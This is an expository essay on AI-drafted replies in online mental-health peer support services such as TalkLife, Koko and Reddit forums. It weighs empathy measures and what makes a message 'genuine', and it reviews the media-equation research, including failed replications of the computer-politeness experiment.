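# AI-drafted replies in online peer support and the media equation

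## Peer support online, and what "genuine" can mean

Online peer support is help that people with personal experience of a difficulty give one another over the internet, usually in writing and without pay. *Qualitative Exploration of the Potential for Adverse Events* (2017) cites a definition of peer support as people "drawing on shared personal experience" to offer knowledge, company, comfort or practical help, which often benefits both sides. The person who posts about a difficulty is the support seeker, and the volunteer who answers is the peer supporter. On some services and in several research prototypes, an AI system now suggests changes to the supporter's reply or writes the whole reply, and the supporter sends the result under their own name.

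### How the services work

TalkLife, a mobile app aimed at young people, looks much like any other social network. Members post to a live feed, sort their posts into categories such as self-harm or relationships, comment on others' posts and tap one-click reactions such as a like or a hug, according to *Young Adults’ Perceptions of 2 Publicly Available Digital Resources for Self-injury*. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021) counted 10.9 million posts and 26.9 million responses from 642,000 users between May 2012 and June 2020, though a good share of these are ordinary chatter, such as Mother's Day greetings. TalkLife tells its users that it is no substitute for professional services.

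Reddit hosts dozens of forums on mental health, including r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. *Supporters First* (2023) analysed comments from 55 of these forums and found that supporters tend to give more emotional support than information, although those who reply most tend to give more information.

Exchanges on Koko are even more limited. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes the service, in which a chatbot carries messages between strangers. The seeker describes a stressful situation, and any negative thoughts that go with it, in at most 950 characters. A supporter answers in at most 600. Both kinds of message average about 223 characters, or roughly forty words, and there is no follow-up conversation. Koko teaches its users to offer acceptance and a more hopeful reading of the situation.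 The average age in a 2017 survey of 496 users was 18.

According to *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), people on all these services support each other anonymously through text, with delays between messages. The seeker can't hear or see the supporter and often doesn't know their name, so they have only the words and the belief that somebody wrote them.

*Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) cites research on another service, 7 Cups, whose users judged peer counselling as effective as psychotherapy and felt that peer counsellors were more genuine than professional therapists. Interviews with 11 users of Tellmi, a British app, suggest a reason. In *Young adults’ experiences of using a young person’s mental health peer support app*, by Cliffe, Linton and colleagues (2024), one user said that professionals are "paid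 to help you", while another liked that peers had "chosen to reply to you". These comments suggest that the decision to answer may be part of the support, whatever the answer contains.

Writing a reply is harder than deciding to write one. 7 Cups teaches its volunteers active listening, but *Helping the Helper* (2023) notes that most online groups give supporters very brief training or none. The Tellmi users worried about wording a reply badly and making a stranger feel worse. One said of posts about sexual abuse or other things outside their own experience, "I prefer not to say anything", but then felt guilty when nobody else had replied either. Seekers notice when nobody replies, and another user compared an unanswered post to "a bit of a slap in the face".

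Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, found the same reluctance among 15 people with experience of Reddit's mental health forums. Eight called themselves mainly observers, and in interviews they said this was because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. One was "scared that I'm gonna say the wrong thing". Both studies used small samples of volunteers, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They still matter when choosing what to compare AI-assisted replies with, because for some posts the alternative is no reply.

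### How much of the reply the machine writes

At the lightest level of AI involvement, the supporter writes a reply and software suggests edits. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried one such tool, HAILEY, with TalkLife supporters in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. HAILEY suggests new sentences and replacements for existing ones, and the supporter can accept, rewrite or ignore each suggestion.

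A full draft goes further: the software writes a whole reply to the seeker's post, which the supporter can change, approve or discard. PeerPen, the tool that Kim and colleagues built on a copy of Reddit's interface, offers both kinds of help through two buttons, "Improve" and "Generate". Many participants generated a draft, asked for improvements and then edited the result by hand, so the two kinds of help are not always separate in practice. From here on, "AI-drafted reply" means any message sent under a person's name whose wording an AI system wholly or partly produced.

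Finally, some replies are sent automatically. Koko tested an unusual version of this in 2016, when its chatbot answered new posts by reusing replies that peers had written to other people. In a listing for its Discord bot, Koko now promises users of its peer support "real humans—never a bot". This rules out automatic replies but doesn't obviously rule out AI drafts, since a volunteer who reads and sends an AI's text is also a real human.

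An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a support seeker posts this:

"Dana left in March and I got all her accounts on top of mine. There's no word on a replacement. I was at my desk till nine again last night, and this morning I sat in the car park and cried before going in. If I was any good at this I'd be coping."

The table gives three replies that the same supporter might send, also invented.

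| Reply | How it came about | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The supporter types it and sends it. | "Same thing at my last job, two people left and I got the lot. It's not you. Does your manager know you're there till nine?" |
| Edited | The supporter types the unaided reply, then accepts two suggestions: a new opening sentence, and a replacement for "It's not you." | "I'm so sorry it got as far as crying in the car park. Same thing at my last job, two people left and I got the lot. Struggling with two people's work doesn't mean you're bad at yours. Does your manager know you're there till nine?" |
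| Fully drafted | The software writes it from the post alone. The supporter reads it and sends it unchanged. | "It sounds like you've been doing two jobs since March, and this morning it all caught up with you. Anyone would find that hard, and it says nothing about how good you are. Could you ask your manager for a hiring date, and which accounts can wait until then? I'm here if you want to talk." |

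### Empathy in the text and empathy in the reader

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts: sharing another person's feelings, taking that person's perspective, and being concerned for them. Carl Rogers, a pioneer of person-centred psychotherapy, described the first two in a passage that Morris and colleagues quote. He wrote that an empathic person feels someone else's pain or pleasure as that person feels it, and sees its causes as that person sees them. Someone can have one part of empathy without the others. A manager may understand why an employee is miserable and not care, and a friend may be upset on someone's behalf but be wrong about why that person is upset.

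None of this is directly visible in a forty-word message, so researchers score what the message contains. The scale behind much of the work on TalkLife comes from Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It looks for three things in a reply:

- emotional reactions, which state the supporter's warmth, compassion or concern ("I feel really sad for you")
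- interpretations, which show an understanding of the seeker's feelings, either by naming them ("This must be terrifying") or by describing a similar experience
- explorations, which ask about feelings the seeker has not mentioned ("Are you feeling alone right now?").

Emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations each score 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, for a maximum of 6. A reply that only gives advice scores 0. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies, and the team trained a classifier on the labels and ran it over 235,000 TalkLife interactions. The average score was 1.09. Supporters did not improve with practice. Over three years on the platform, their emotional reactions fell by 36%, and their interpretations and explorations barely changed.

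A score of this kind measures expressed empathy, the empathy that raters or a classifier find in the text. On a rough reading of the scale, the unaided reply about Dana's accounts scores 2 points, all for the matching experience at the supporter's last job. The question about the manager adds no points because it asks for a fact, not a feeling. The edited reply scores 4 because its new first sentence states sorrow outright. The supporter may well have been just as sorry before clicking the button but hadn't said so.

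Perceived empathy is what the reader feels or attributes to the sender, and it can differ from the score. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2020 paper, but say that asking people in distress to rate the empathy of replies is difficult and ethically risky. They rely instead on psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy with good outcomes. The HAILEY trial also uses expressed empathy in place of perceived empathy. This is reasonable for ordinary conversation. But a therapist normally has to understand something of what a client means before saying something understanding, and that effort may account for part of the link with good outcomes. If software writes the sentence, the link could weaken, and a higher score would not show this.

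In TalkLife's records, seekers gave 45% more likes to replies with strong expressions of empathy than to replies with none. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more answers than replies that asked nothing, perhaps because a good question is more useful than pleasing. These are correlations, and a like is a weak measure of feeling understood, but they suggest that readers respond quite differently to things the six-point total adds together.

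### Three senses of "genuine"

People who call a supportive message genuine, or complain that it isn't, can mean at least three things. They may mean that the message fits, so the words suit this person in this situation. They may mean that it is sincere, so the sender paid attention to the post and meant what they sent. Or they may mean that what the reader believes about the sender is true, for instance that a stranger typed the message.

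People regularly write replies that don't fit the post they are answering, even without AI. Plenty of unaided replies on TalkLife say little more than "Same" or "Been there". Kushner and Sharma (2020), in *Bursts of Activity*, separated these bare phrases from replies that add some context, such as what happened to the supporter last year, and their results suggest that users benefit more from giving and receiving replies with context. A poor fit can also hurt. A Tellmi user described posting about feeling like a burden and getting a reply from someone who had misunderstood, which read almost like agreement. Nothing suggests that the person who replied was insincere, and the user was not deceived about who had written the reply.

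Sincerity is harder to check, because it concerns how the text came to be written. Morris and colleagues suggest that the effort of composing a supportive message may matter as much as its substance, since it can be powerful to know that someone has thought about your situation. A forum moderator whom Kim and colleagues interviewed predicted that a seeker in crisis who discovered that a reply came from an AI would conclude that the responder "can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". But people can be sincere in using words they didn't write, as when they carefully choose a printed condolence card and mean what it says.

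The fully drafted reply to the post about Dana's accounts shows that a reply can be genuine in one of the three senses but not in the others. It fits the post because it acknowledges the months of double work and the bad morning, and it answers the self-reproach in the seeker's last sentence, arguably better than the unaided reply, which ignores the crying. Whether it is sincere depends on facts outside the text. One supporter might read the post twice, find in the draft what they were struggling to say, and send it. Another might send it after three seconds and move on to the next post. The final line, "I'm here if you want to talk", is a promise from the first supporter but may be an empty phrase from the second, and the seeker sees the same words either way. In both cases, a seeker who assumes that a volunteer composed the message is wrong.

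A label saying that an AI wrote the draft would correct the seeker's belief about who wrote it, but would not change how well the words fit or how much attention the supporter paid, which are the other two senses of "genuine". The edited reply is harder to judge because it includes the supporter's own experience, but the software wrote its most sympathetic sentence. A seeker who thought the supporter had written the whole message would be mostly right, but wrong about the sentence that may have touched them most.

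Koko's recycled replies failed differently. Many may have fitted the user's situation well enough, and a person had written each one, presumably sincerely. But that person had written it for somebody else. The bot presented the words as its own, so users who thought a machine had written them were also mistaken.

AI-drafted replies raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether such a reply makes a support seeker feel understood, and whether that feeling lasts once the seeker learns that a machine helped write it. The media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's claim that people respond socially to media even when they know they are not dealing with a person, gives some reason to expect the feeling to last. The second is whether AI drafts help volunteers say what they already meant but could not phrase, or teach them to accept stock wording instead of judging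 for themselves what the seeker needs to hear.

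## The media equation: the claim, the experiments and the failed replication

The media equation takes its name from Reeves and Nass's 1996 book *The Media Equation*, which drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people's dealings with computers, television and other media are "fundamentally social and natural", just like their dealings with real people and places. "Natural" refers to the physical world. For example, when something on a screen moves towards viewers, they react as if it were really approaching. "Social" refers to things like manners, flattery and stereotypes, and this half of the claim is relevant to written replies. Researchers call the part about computers "computers are social actors", or CASA. They use the same name for the kind of experiment behind it, in which a computer replaces one of the people in a study of how people treat each other.

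Reeves and Nass wrote that every group they had tested responded this way, including children, students, business people and technology experts, and that the response was automatic. Plain text on an ordinary monitor was enough to produce it. They thought people rarely mistake computers for human beings, an error they called anthropomorphism. In their view, someone can know that a computer has no feelings and still be lenient with it.

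Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people did better by responding at once than by stopping to check. Television and computers arrived too recently for the brain to have adapted. They illustrated this with a story about a US congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis brought along her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. After the puppet gave its opinion, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed.

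Reeves and Nass did allow that people can override the response by deliberate thought, as when a frightened cinema-goer repeats "it's only a movie". But this takes effort, is hard to keep up, tends to fail when people are tired or distracted, and makes the cinema-goer lose track of the plot. This exception makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who treats a computer as a mere machine may have been making that effort. But Reeves and Nass say such efforts are unusual. If they are right, a large group of ordinary people doing an ordinary task should still show the social response on average.

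### Old brains or old habits

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", taking the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People act mindlessly in this sense when a few features of a situation set off a familiar routine, which psychologists call a script, and they don't check whether the rest of the situation fits. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, give the example of ordering a beer at a local bar, which regulars can do without working out each step. When a computer asks a question in plain English and waits for the answer, it starts a conversation script, and the user carries on with it despite all the signs that nobody is there.

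Nass and his co-workers explained a wide range of experiments this way. Gambino and colleagues recount that participants rated a machine with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more expert on computers. Nass also used the method to study teamwork, with a computer as the teammate. In another study, which used televisions instead of computers, people thought a set labelled as a specialist showed better content than one labelled as a generalist.

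Evolution and mindlessness lead to different predictions about the effect of time, though they are often presented as one explanation. If people respond socially to computers because of how the brain evolved, thirty years of living with computers should change nothing, whereas if they do so out of habit, they could form new habits with enough practice. Nass and Moon describe politeness and reciprocity as "overlearned" behaviours, which people have practised so often that they no longer need to think about them. That sounds more like habit than evolution, which would allow the responses to change.

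The account is vague about what triggers a script. Lew and Walther (2023), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, list the features that Nass and Moon thought made a mindless response more likely: the machine uses natural language, fills a role that people usually fill, and gives replies that depend on several things the user has already said. Nass and Moon said that an object needs "enough cues", but not how many. According to Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Nass and Moon also conceded that the theory couldn't pinpoint when and why mindless behaviour would occur. So when an experiment finds no social response, a defender of the theory can reply that the machine offered too few cues. The politeness experiment is a good test because Reeves and Nass reported a large effect with a computer that offered hardly any cues, so a defender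 can't use that reply to explain a failed replication.

### Polite to a computer

Reeves and Nass describe their method as taking a result about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the experiment again. To study politeness, they started with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would answer Koch more kindly than they would answer a pollster who asked about him. Their answers to Koch would also be more alike, because politeness pushes everyone towards the same reply.

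In the computer version, first published in 1994, each participant worked alone through four stages:

1. **Tutoring.** The computer displayed twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each one, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. They believed that their answers determined which facts came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
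2. **Test.** The computer asked twelve multiple-choice questions.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told all participants that they had got the same eight questions right. It also praised its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well", so that nobody could doubt what a polite answer would be.
4. **Evaluation.** Participants rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Half did this on the computer that had taught them and half on a different one.

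The experimenters removed almost everything that might have made the machine seem human. It had no voice, face or name, and it referred to itself as "this computer" and never as "I".

Participants who gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them were more positive on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Afterwards, all of them said confidently that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. All used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs. In a second experiment, people who filled in a paper questionnaire were about as frank as those who had moved to another computer. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, which used recorded human speech instead of text, and the voices made people no more polite than the text had.

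One objection is that participants were being polite to the programmer. This matters here because an AI-drafted reply in peer support has a person behind it. Reeves and Nass answer that nobody mentioned the programmer when asked, but this is weak evidence because they also argue that people can't report why they respond to media as they do. Their better answer is that participants who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have softened the ratings on either machine.

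The size of the study is a more serious problem. Reeves and Nass mention twenty-two participants in the first experiment, and a later account gives ten in each condition. The reported difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is huge for social psychology. Small studies often produce inflated estimates of an effect, because with so few people only a very large difference will be statistically significant.

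### Flattery and confiding

Rating a tutoring program is very different from being comforted by one, but two other experiments in the same tradition come closer to comfort. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Nass tested flattery, and Gambino and colleagues summarise the result as a preference for computers that flatter over those that don't. People responded well to the praise even when they knew it was unrelated to how they had performed.

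A support seeker who knows that software wrote "anyone would find that hard" is in a similar position, since the words are pleasant but perhaps nobody felt the sympathy they express. People can enjoy praise just because it sounds good, but to feel understood they have to believe that someone has grasped what happened to them. Empty praise could therefore still work in cases where empty sympathy would not.

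Later work reviewed by Lombard and Xu suggests that flattery by computer doesn't affect everyone equally. Analytical thinkers responded to it less than intuitive thinkers. Adding a cartoon character made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but didn't make its flattery more effective. People with more experience of computers reported more positive feelings when a computer flattered them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only novices are susceptible.

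The other experiment was about confiding. People often reveal something personal when someone else does so first. Youngme Moon reported in 2000 that people also told a computer more about themselves if it first gave some information about itself. Peer support depends heavily on such exchanges, as when a supporter answers a post about overwork with "Same thing at my last job".

Moon's result concerns what people will tell a machine at the start, and their openness may not last. Lew and Walther cite a study in which people confided less and less in a chatbot over time, and an analysis of chat transcripts in which people were more agreeable and more open with humans than with chatbots. A support seeker might therefore respond warmly to the first machine-written message and less warmly to the tenth, and a single-session experiment would not show that change.

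### The experiment repeated

For nearly thirty years, researchers tried the politeness experiment on other devices without repeating the original. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, calls her study the first direct replication. Working at Radboud University in the Netherlands, she used an ordinary desktop computer and followed the published scripts, with the same facts, test and self-praise. Her 132 participants had an average age of about 23. Seventy-four rated the computer that had taught them on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. She chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, about a third of the original effect.

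| | Original study | Heyselaar |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the two conditions | about 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings on a different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Neither sign of politeness appeared. The average ratings were the same to one decimal place, and the small difference in spread was not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation, a true difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations is unlikely with groups of this size. A slight tendency to be polite could still exist, but it would be much smaller than the effect reported in the 1990s.

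Heyselaar attributes the difference in results to novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on its own performance was new to them. Today's students have known such programs all their lives. In support, she cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. She suggests that people still respond socially to chatbots and robots because the technology is fairly new, and that they may stop doing so within a generation.

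Her own experiment can't establish this, because it didn't vary how familiar the technology was. She also sorts earlier studies into those that used new technology and found social responses, and those that used familiar technology and found none, but the sorting looks convenient. For instance, she classes a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar and a lost robot that asked people for help in 2016 as new. A simpler possibility is that the original effect was never as large as it looked. A null result in 2023 can't show whether people have changed or the first study was wrong.

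An experiment with robots helps separate these explanations, since few people have spoken to one. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students talk briefly with a humanoid robot and then rate it, using the same robot, a different robot or a tablet computer. Only five had taken part in a robot experiment before. If novelty produces politeness, these students should have given kinder ratings when the robot itself asked for them. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study as a failed replication and quotes its abstract as saying that "the data did not support the hypotheses". This result counts against novelty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter because robots differ from desktop computers in many ways.

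Heyselaar admits that she couldn't get the original model of computer and that she tested only politeness, not the other social responses in the theory. She also points out that people now tend to assume all their devices are connected, so participants may have felt that the first computer would "see" what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, since both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the original polite group. They would also look like this if Dutch students simply thought the tutoring was decent.

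A paper questionnaire could have helped to tell these apart, because people don't think of paper as connected to the internet. The original study had a paper condition. Heyselaar left it out because people might answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. Her reason was sensible at the time, but without that condition she lacked the most useful comparison for testing the objection she later raised.

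At least one social response to computers has replicated better than politeness. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated, with some changes, a study of chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still increased social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original. This result is arguably more relevant to written support than the politeness experiment, because it concerns how wording affects the reader rather than whether people are polite to a machine.

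### The same words from a person and from a program

The claim that media equal real life implies that people treat computers and humans alike. The politeness experiment did not test this, because none of its participants dealt with a person. A test would have to give two groups the same messages and vary only whether they believe the source is a computer or a person.

*Media Inequality in Conversation*, a 2003 paper by Shechtman and Horowitz, reports an experiment with 130 students. Each student imagined being stranded in a desert after a plane crash and ranked twelve salvaged items, such as a torch and a litre of water, by how useful they would be. They then discussed the rankings by text with a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room. In fact, a computer chose every reply from the same table of prepared comments.

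Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote more than those who thought they were talking to a computer, averaging 35 words per comment rather than 28, and spent longer doing so. The biggest difference was in what Shechtman and Horowitz call relationship behaviour: compliments, personal remarks, advice, questions that defer to the partner, and also sarcasm and annoyance. Students made an average of 11.9 such statements to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed computer. When the partner's comments were bossy, assertive students became openly hostile, but only if they thought the partner was a person. Two coders who read the transcripts without knowing what each student had been told guessed it correctly in 79% of cases.

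Some students still complimented a program or told it about themselves, which is why the figure is 2.8 rather than zero. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that mindless habit may account for this behaviour. If so, conversational text is enough to produce a small social response from almost anyone. Believing that a person is present adds a much larger one, because people have reasons to build a relationship with a person that they don't have with a program. Shechtman and Horowitz say that their study can't confirm this division.

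Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used a mock job interview. Forty students answered ten questions recorded in a voice that software had distorted so that it could pass for a person or a machine. Students who believed the interviewer was human smiled during 13% of their answers, compared with 8% for those who believed it was a computer. They also spoke to fill silences in 47% of their answers, compared with 28%. Yet the two groups rated the interviewer as similarly nice, likeable and competent, and being accepted or rejected for the imaginary job affected mood similarly in both groups.

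Reeves and Nass distrusted what people say about their responses to media, because their own participants denied being polite while the ratings they gave suggested otherwise. Aharoni and Fridlund's results suggest that ratings can mislead too. From the ratings alone, they might have concluded that the students treated human and computer alike, but the smiles showed that they didn't. The ratings are also weak evidence of equal treatment because, as Aharoni and Fridlund acknowledge, forty people are too few to reveal a modest difference. Many students in the "human" group suspected that the interviewer wasn't human, so even a doubtful belief in a human listener seems to have been enough to change their behaviour.

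In both experiments, people could smile at or compliment a partner who seemed to be listening. A person who reads a single supportive message may not reply at all. The results are therefore better evidence of how people act towards a sender than of how comforted they feel by the message.

### Revised theories

Gambino and colleagues keep the idea of mindlessness but drop the assumption that people have only human scripts to apply. They argue that people have now had enough practice with computers to develop separate scripts for machines, which they apply just as automatically. Fewer than 40% of US households owned a computer in 1997, and over 80% did by 2016. Someone who gives a voice assistant a command without saying "please" is following a routine learned from voice assistants, without thinking carefully about what the assistant is.

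This would explain why studies of people who use a machine for weeks often give different results from studies of first encounters. Children in one study responded less and less socially to a robot as it failed to meet their expectations. But experience doesn't always make people colder. Gambino and colleagues also cite people who did not trust a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months. They suggest that people might also carry habits learned from machines into their dealings with humans.

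As Lew and Walther point out, Gambino and colleagues give no examples of how researchers could measure or test the difference between a human script and a machine script. Without a way to tell the scripts apart, researchers could make almost any result fit the revision by saying that people who are polite to a chatbot are using a human script and people who are rude to it are using a machine one.

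Gambino and colleagues also stress that the machine must appear to be the source of the message, a condition that readers of the original theory often miss. A phone that delivers a friend's text is only a channel, so the theory isn't needed to explain why the text seems friendly. AI-drafted replies don't fit neatly into either category, because software writes the words and a person sends them.

Lombard and Xu divide the cues into primary cues, any one of which is enough to make a machine seem like a social being, and secondary cues, which do so only sometimes. Faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and humanlike or animal-like shapes are primary. Language is secondary because its effect depends on how it is used. Warm, informal wording produces stronger responses than cold, formal wording. They propose that the quality of the cues matters more than the number, and that people differ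 in how readily they respond.

If the revised theory is right, a written message triggers social responses less strongly than a face or a voice does. This contradicts Reeves and Nass's original finding that a voice added nothing to text. Lombard and Xu also distinguish mindless anthropomorphism, which strong cues trigger without any thought, from mindful anthropomorphism, in which someone deliberately attributes human qualities to a thing, as when a driver names a beloved car. A person who takes comfort from a chatbot's message while fully aware of what it is might be doing either.

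Lombard and Xu offer nine propositions for others to test, which is more than the original theory did, but some are hard to disprove. One is that every media technology has at least some potential to produce a social response. They also argue that a study in which people treated machines differently from humans wouldn't refute the theory, because people also treat children, strangers and friends differently. That's true, but a theory that allows for any pattern of treatment doesn't predict much.

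Lew and Walther ran an experiment to test two theories that predict different results. One holds that people apply human scripts to machines, so a good reply should earn the same credit whether a person or a chatbot sends it. The other holds that people overreact to surprises, so a chatbot that does something unexpectedly well should get more credit than a human who does the same thing. In a pilot survey of 97 people, respondents expected chatbots to answer faster than human salespeople, but with more scripted and less personal replies.

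In the main study, 258 people watched a simulated chat between a customer and a representative of an online shoe shop. The introduction described the representative as either an employee or a chatbot. The representative answered after either 8 or 40 seconds. Some replies referred back to what the customer had said, for instance by mentioning Singapore, where he had just moved, and the shoe size he wanted. Others gave the same information in general terms.

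Fast replies that referred to the customer's details earned the highest ratings for competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Ratings did not differ significantly between viewers who thought a human had written the replies and those who thought a chatbot had. Viewers did not rate chatbots higher for surprising them or mark them down more for being slow, so the results did not support the theory about expectations. The goodwill result is the most relevant to peer support because the scale measured whether the representative seemed to care. Supposed humans scored 4.27 out of 7 and supposed chatbots 4.21.

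The label did affect social attraction, which covers questions such as whether the representative could be a friend. Representatives labelled human scored 4.06 and those labelled chatbots scored 3.30, regardless of how they replied. Lew and Walther conclude that people judge how well a chatbot does its job much as they would judge a human, but judge differently what sort of relationship they could have with it. A shoe shop representative's job is to answer questions about shoes, whereas in peer support the relationship may be a large part of the job.

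The viewers were watching somebody else's conversation about shoes, so they had little reason to mind whether the representative cared. Lew and Walther also excluded the 115 of their 485 recruits who couldn't correctly recall whether the representative was a human or a chatbot, although some of these failed other checks too. The exclusion makes sense in a test of what labels do, but it means that the results describe people who noticed the label, and many readers evidently don't notice it.

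### Which version still stands

The claim that the media equation is universal and automatic is no longer credible. Its classic experiment found a very large effect in about twenty people, but Heyselaar's faithful replication, with more than six times as many, found none. Even if Heyselaar's participants were polite to both computers, which would have hidden the effect, Shechtman and Horowitz showed that people can display four times as much relationship behaviour in response to identical messages when they think a human wrote them. That difference should not exist if people automatically treat computers as they treat other people.

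The weaker version, that people respond socially to machines to a degree that depends on the cues and on what they believe, has held up better. Conversational wording still gives readers a sense that somebody is there, and people have complimented and confided in programs they knew were programs. Reeves and Nass were right that knowing something is a machine doesn't eliminate the social response, but they underestimated how much that knowledge can weaken it.

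How experience affects the response is much less certain. Heyselaar thinks familiarity weakens it, but politeness did not return with new and unfamiliar robots, and experienced computer users enjoyed flattery more than others did. Gambino and colleagues may be right that experience changes the response rather than simply weakening it, but nobody can say much about the direction of the change until someone can measure the scripts.

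The machines in the main experiments here all used prepared messages, whereas a language model can respond specifically to what a support seeker has just written. Lew and Walther found that quick replies that did this seemed more caring, whether people attributed them to a human or a chatbot. This gives some reason to expect a well-fitted reply to seem caring even to a reader who knows its source. Their results on friendship give an equally good reason to expect that reader to feel less connected to the sender.

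## What the media equation predicts when a machine drafts and a person sends

Reeves and Nass built their theory for a person interacting with a machine, but an AI-drafted reply involves two relationships. The supporter works with a drafting tool, much as the students in the politeness experiment worked with a tutoring program. The seeker reads a message from the supporter and may never see the tool. The theory applies fairly directly to the supporter, but it needs some adapting to predict anything about the seeker.

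*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computer system "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The AI-drafted reply that reaches the seeker fits this definition. A chat with Siri or Alexa doesn't, because neither represents another person, and by the same reasoning a supporter's exchanges with the drafting tool don't either.

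Hancock and colleagues classify these systems partly by magnitude (how much the system changes the message) and autonomy (how far it acts without the sender's supervision). A full draft that a supporter reads and approves is high in magnitude but low in autonomy. If the supporter starts sending drafts without reading them, the tool has almost as much autonomy as an automatic system, even though the software hasn't changed.

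### Whom the seeker is answering

Source orientation refers to who or what people think they are communicating with. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people who respond socially to a computer are actually responding to an unseen person. In their first experiment, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. A second experiment replaced the programmers with an imagined person elsewhere on a network. In both experiments, the two groups responded differently. Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally respond to the computer itself, since mentioning a person would otherwise have made no difference.

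This result rules out one objection to the media equation but raises another. The computer behaved identically in both conditions, so the difference must have come from what people believed about the source. But according to the media equation, such beliefs should hardly matter.

People also tend to respond to the nearest apparent source. Television viewers respond to the newsreader rather than whoever wrote the bulletin. On a support app the nearest source is the supporter, and the software is out of sight, like the programmer in the experiment. A seeker who gets an unlabelled reply thinks a person wrote it, so ordinary feelings about people can explain any comfort it gives. Studies of unlabelled replies therefore can't confirm the media equation.

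A label gives the seeker two possible sources to respond to. Hancock and colleagues suggest that readers might stop treating the wording as information about the sender, or might still hold the sender responsible for all of it, as they do with spelling mistakes that a spellchecker should have caught. In one experiment they cite, people whose conversation went badly blamed their partner less if an AI had suggested replies. In *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) describe the same pattern, but add that when a conversation went well, trust was higher with AI help than without it. A seeker might therefore blame the software for a clumsy sentence and still thank the supporter for a good one.

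### The argument about the reader

A defender of the media equation could build an argument about AI-drafted replies like this:

1. Social cues, such as warm and responsive wording, produce social responses whatever the reader believes about the source.
2. An AI-drafted reply contains these cues.
3. The reply therefore comforts the reader.
4. Knowing that software wrote the reply reduces the comfort only while the reader makes an effort to keep that in mind.
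5. Disclosure should therefore matter when something draws attention to it, and fade otherwise.

Experiments that varied only the supposed source have already weakened the claim that cues work whatever people believe. Gambino and colleagues' proposal that people now have separate scripts for machines suggests a further problem. Someone who has read dozens of automated apologies for late parcels may have learned to skip "We understand how frustrating this must be" and look for the delivery date. If seekers have a similar habit with AI text, a label could trigger it, and they would discount the sympathy as automatically as Reeves and Nass thought people would accept it. Nobody has shown that seekers have this habit, but it is at least as plausible as the habit the original theory relies on.

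An AI draft contains social cues, since it names feelings and picks up details from the post. But a cue may lose its effect once readers learn that it is no longer informative. Hancock and colleagues note that people who communicate in writing judge each other largely by the content and style of their language. They suggest that style may become less informative as readers learn that AI alters it. A draft written from the post alone also lacks some cues that matter in peer support. For example, it can't truthfully include "Same thing at my last job" unless the supporter provides that experience.

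Even if the cues produce a social response, such as thanks, the seeker may not feel comforted. The most encouraging evidence comes from a study summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). Participants who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. But some of that benefit may have come from putting the trouble into words, which a seeker has already done by the time a reply arrives. The study is better evidence that a machine can be a useful listener than that a short machine-written reply is comforting.

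The claim about effort rests on the comparison with frightening films, which demand constant effort because new images keep arriving. A supportive message may be more like a letter that turns out to be forged. The recipient can go on disbelieving it without concentrating, because the discovery has changed what the letter means. If a label works that way, its effect should last without effort from the seeker.

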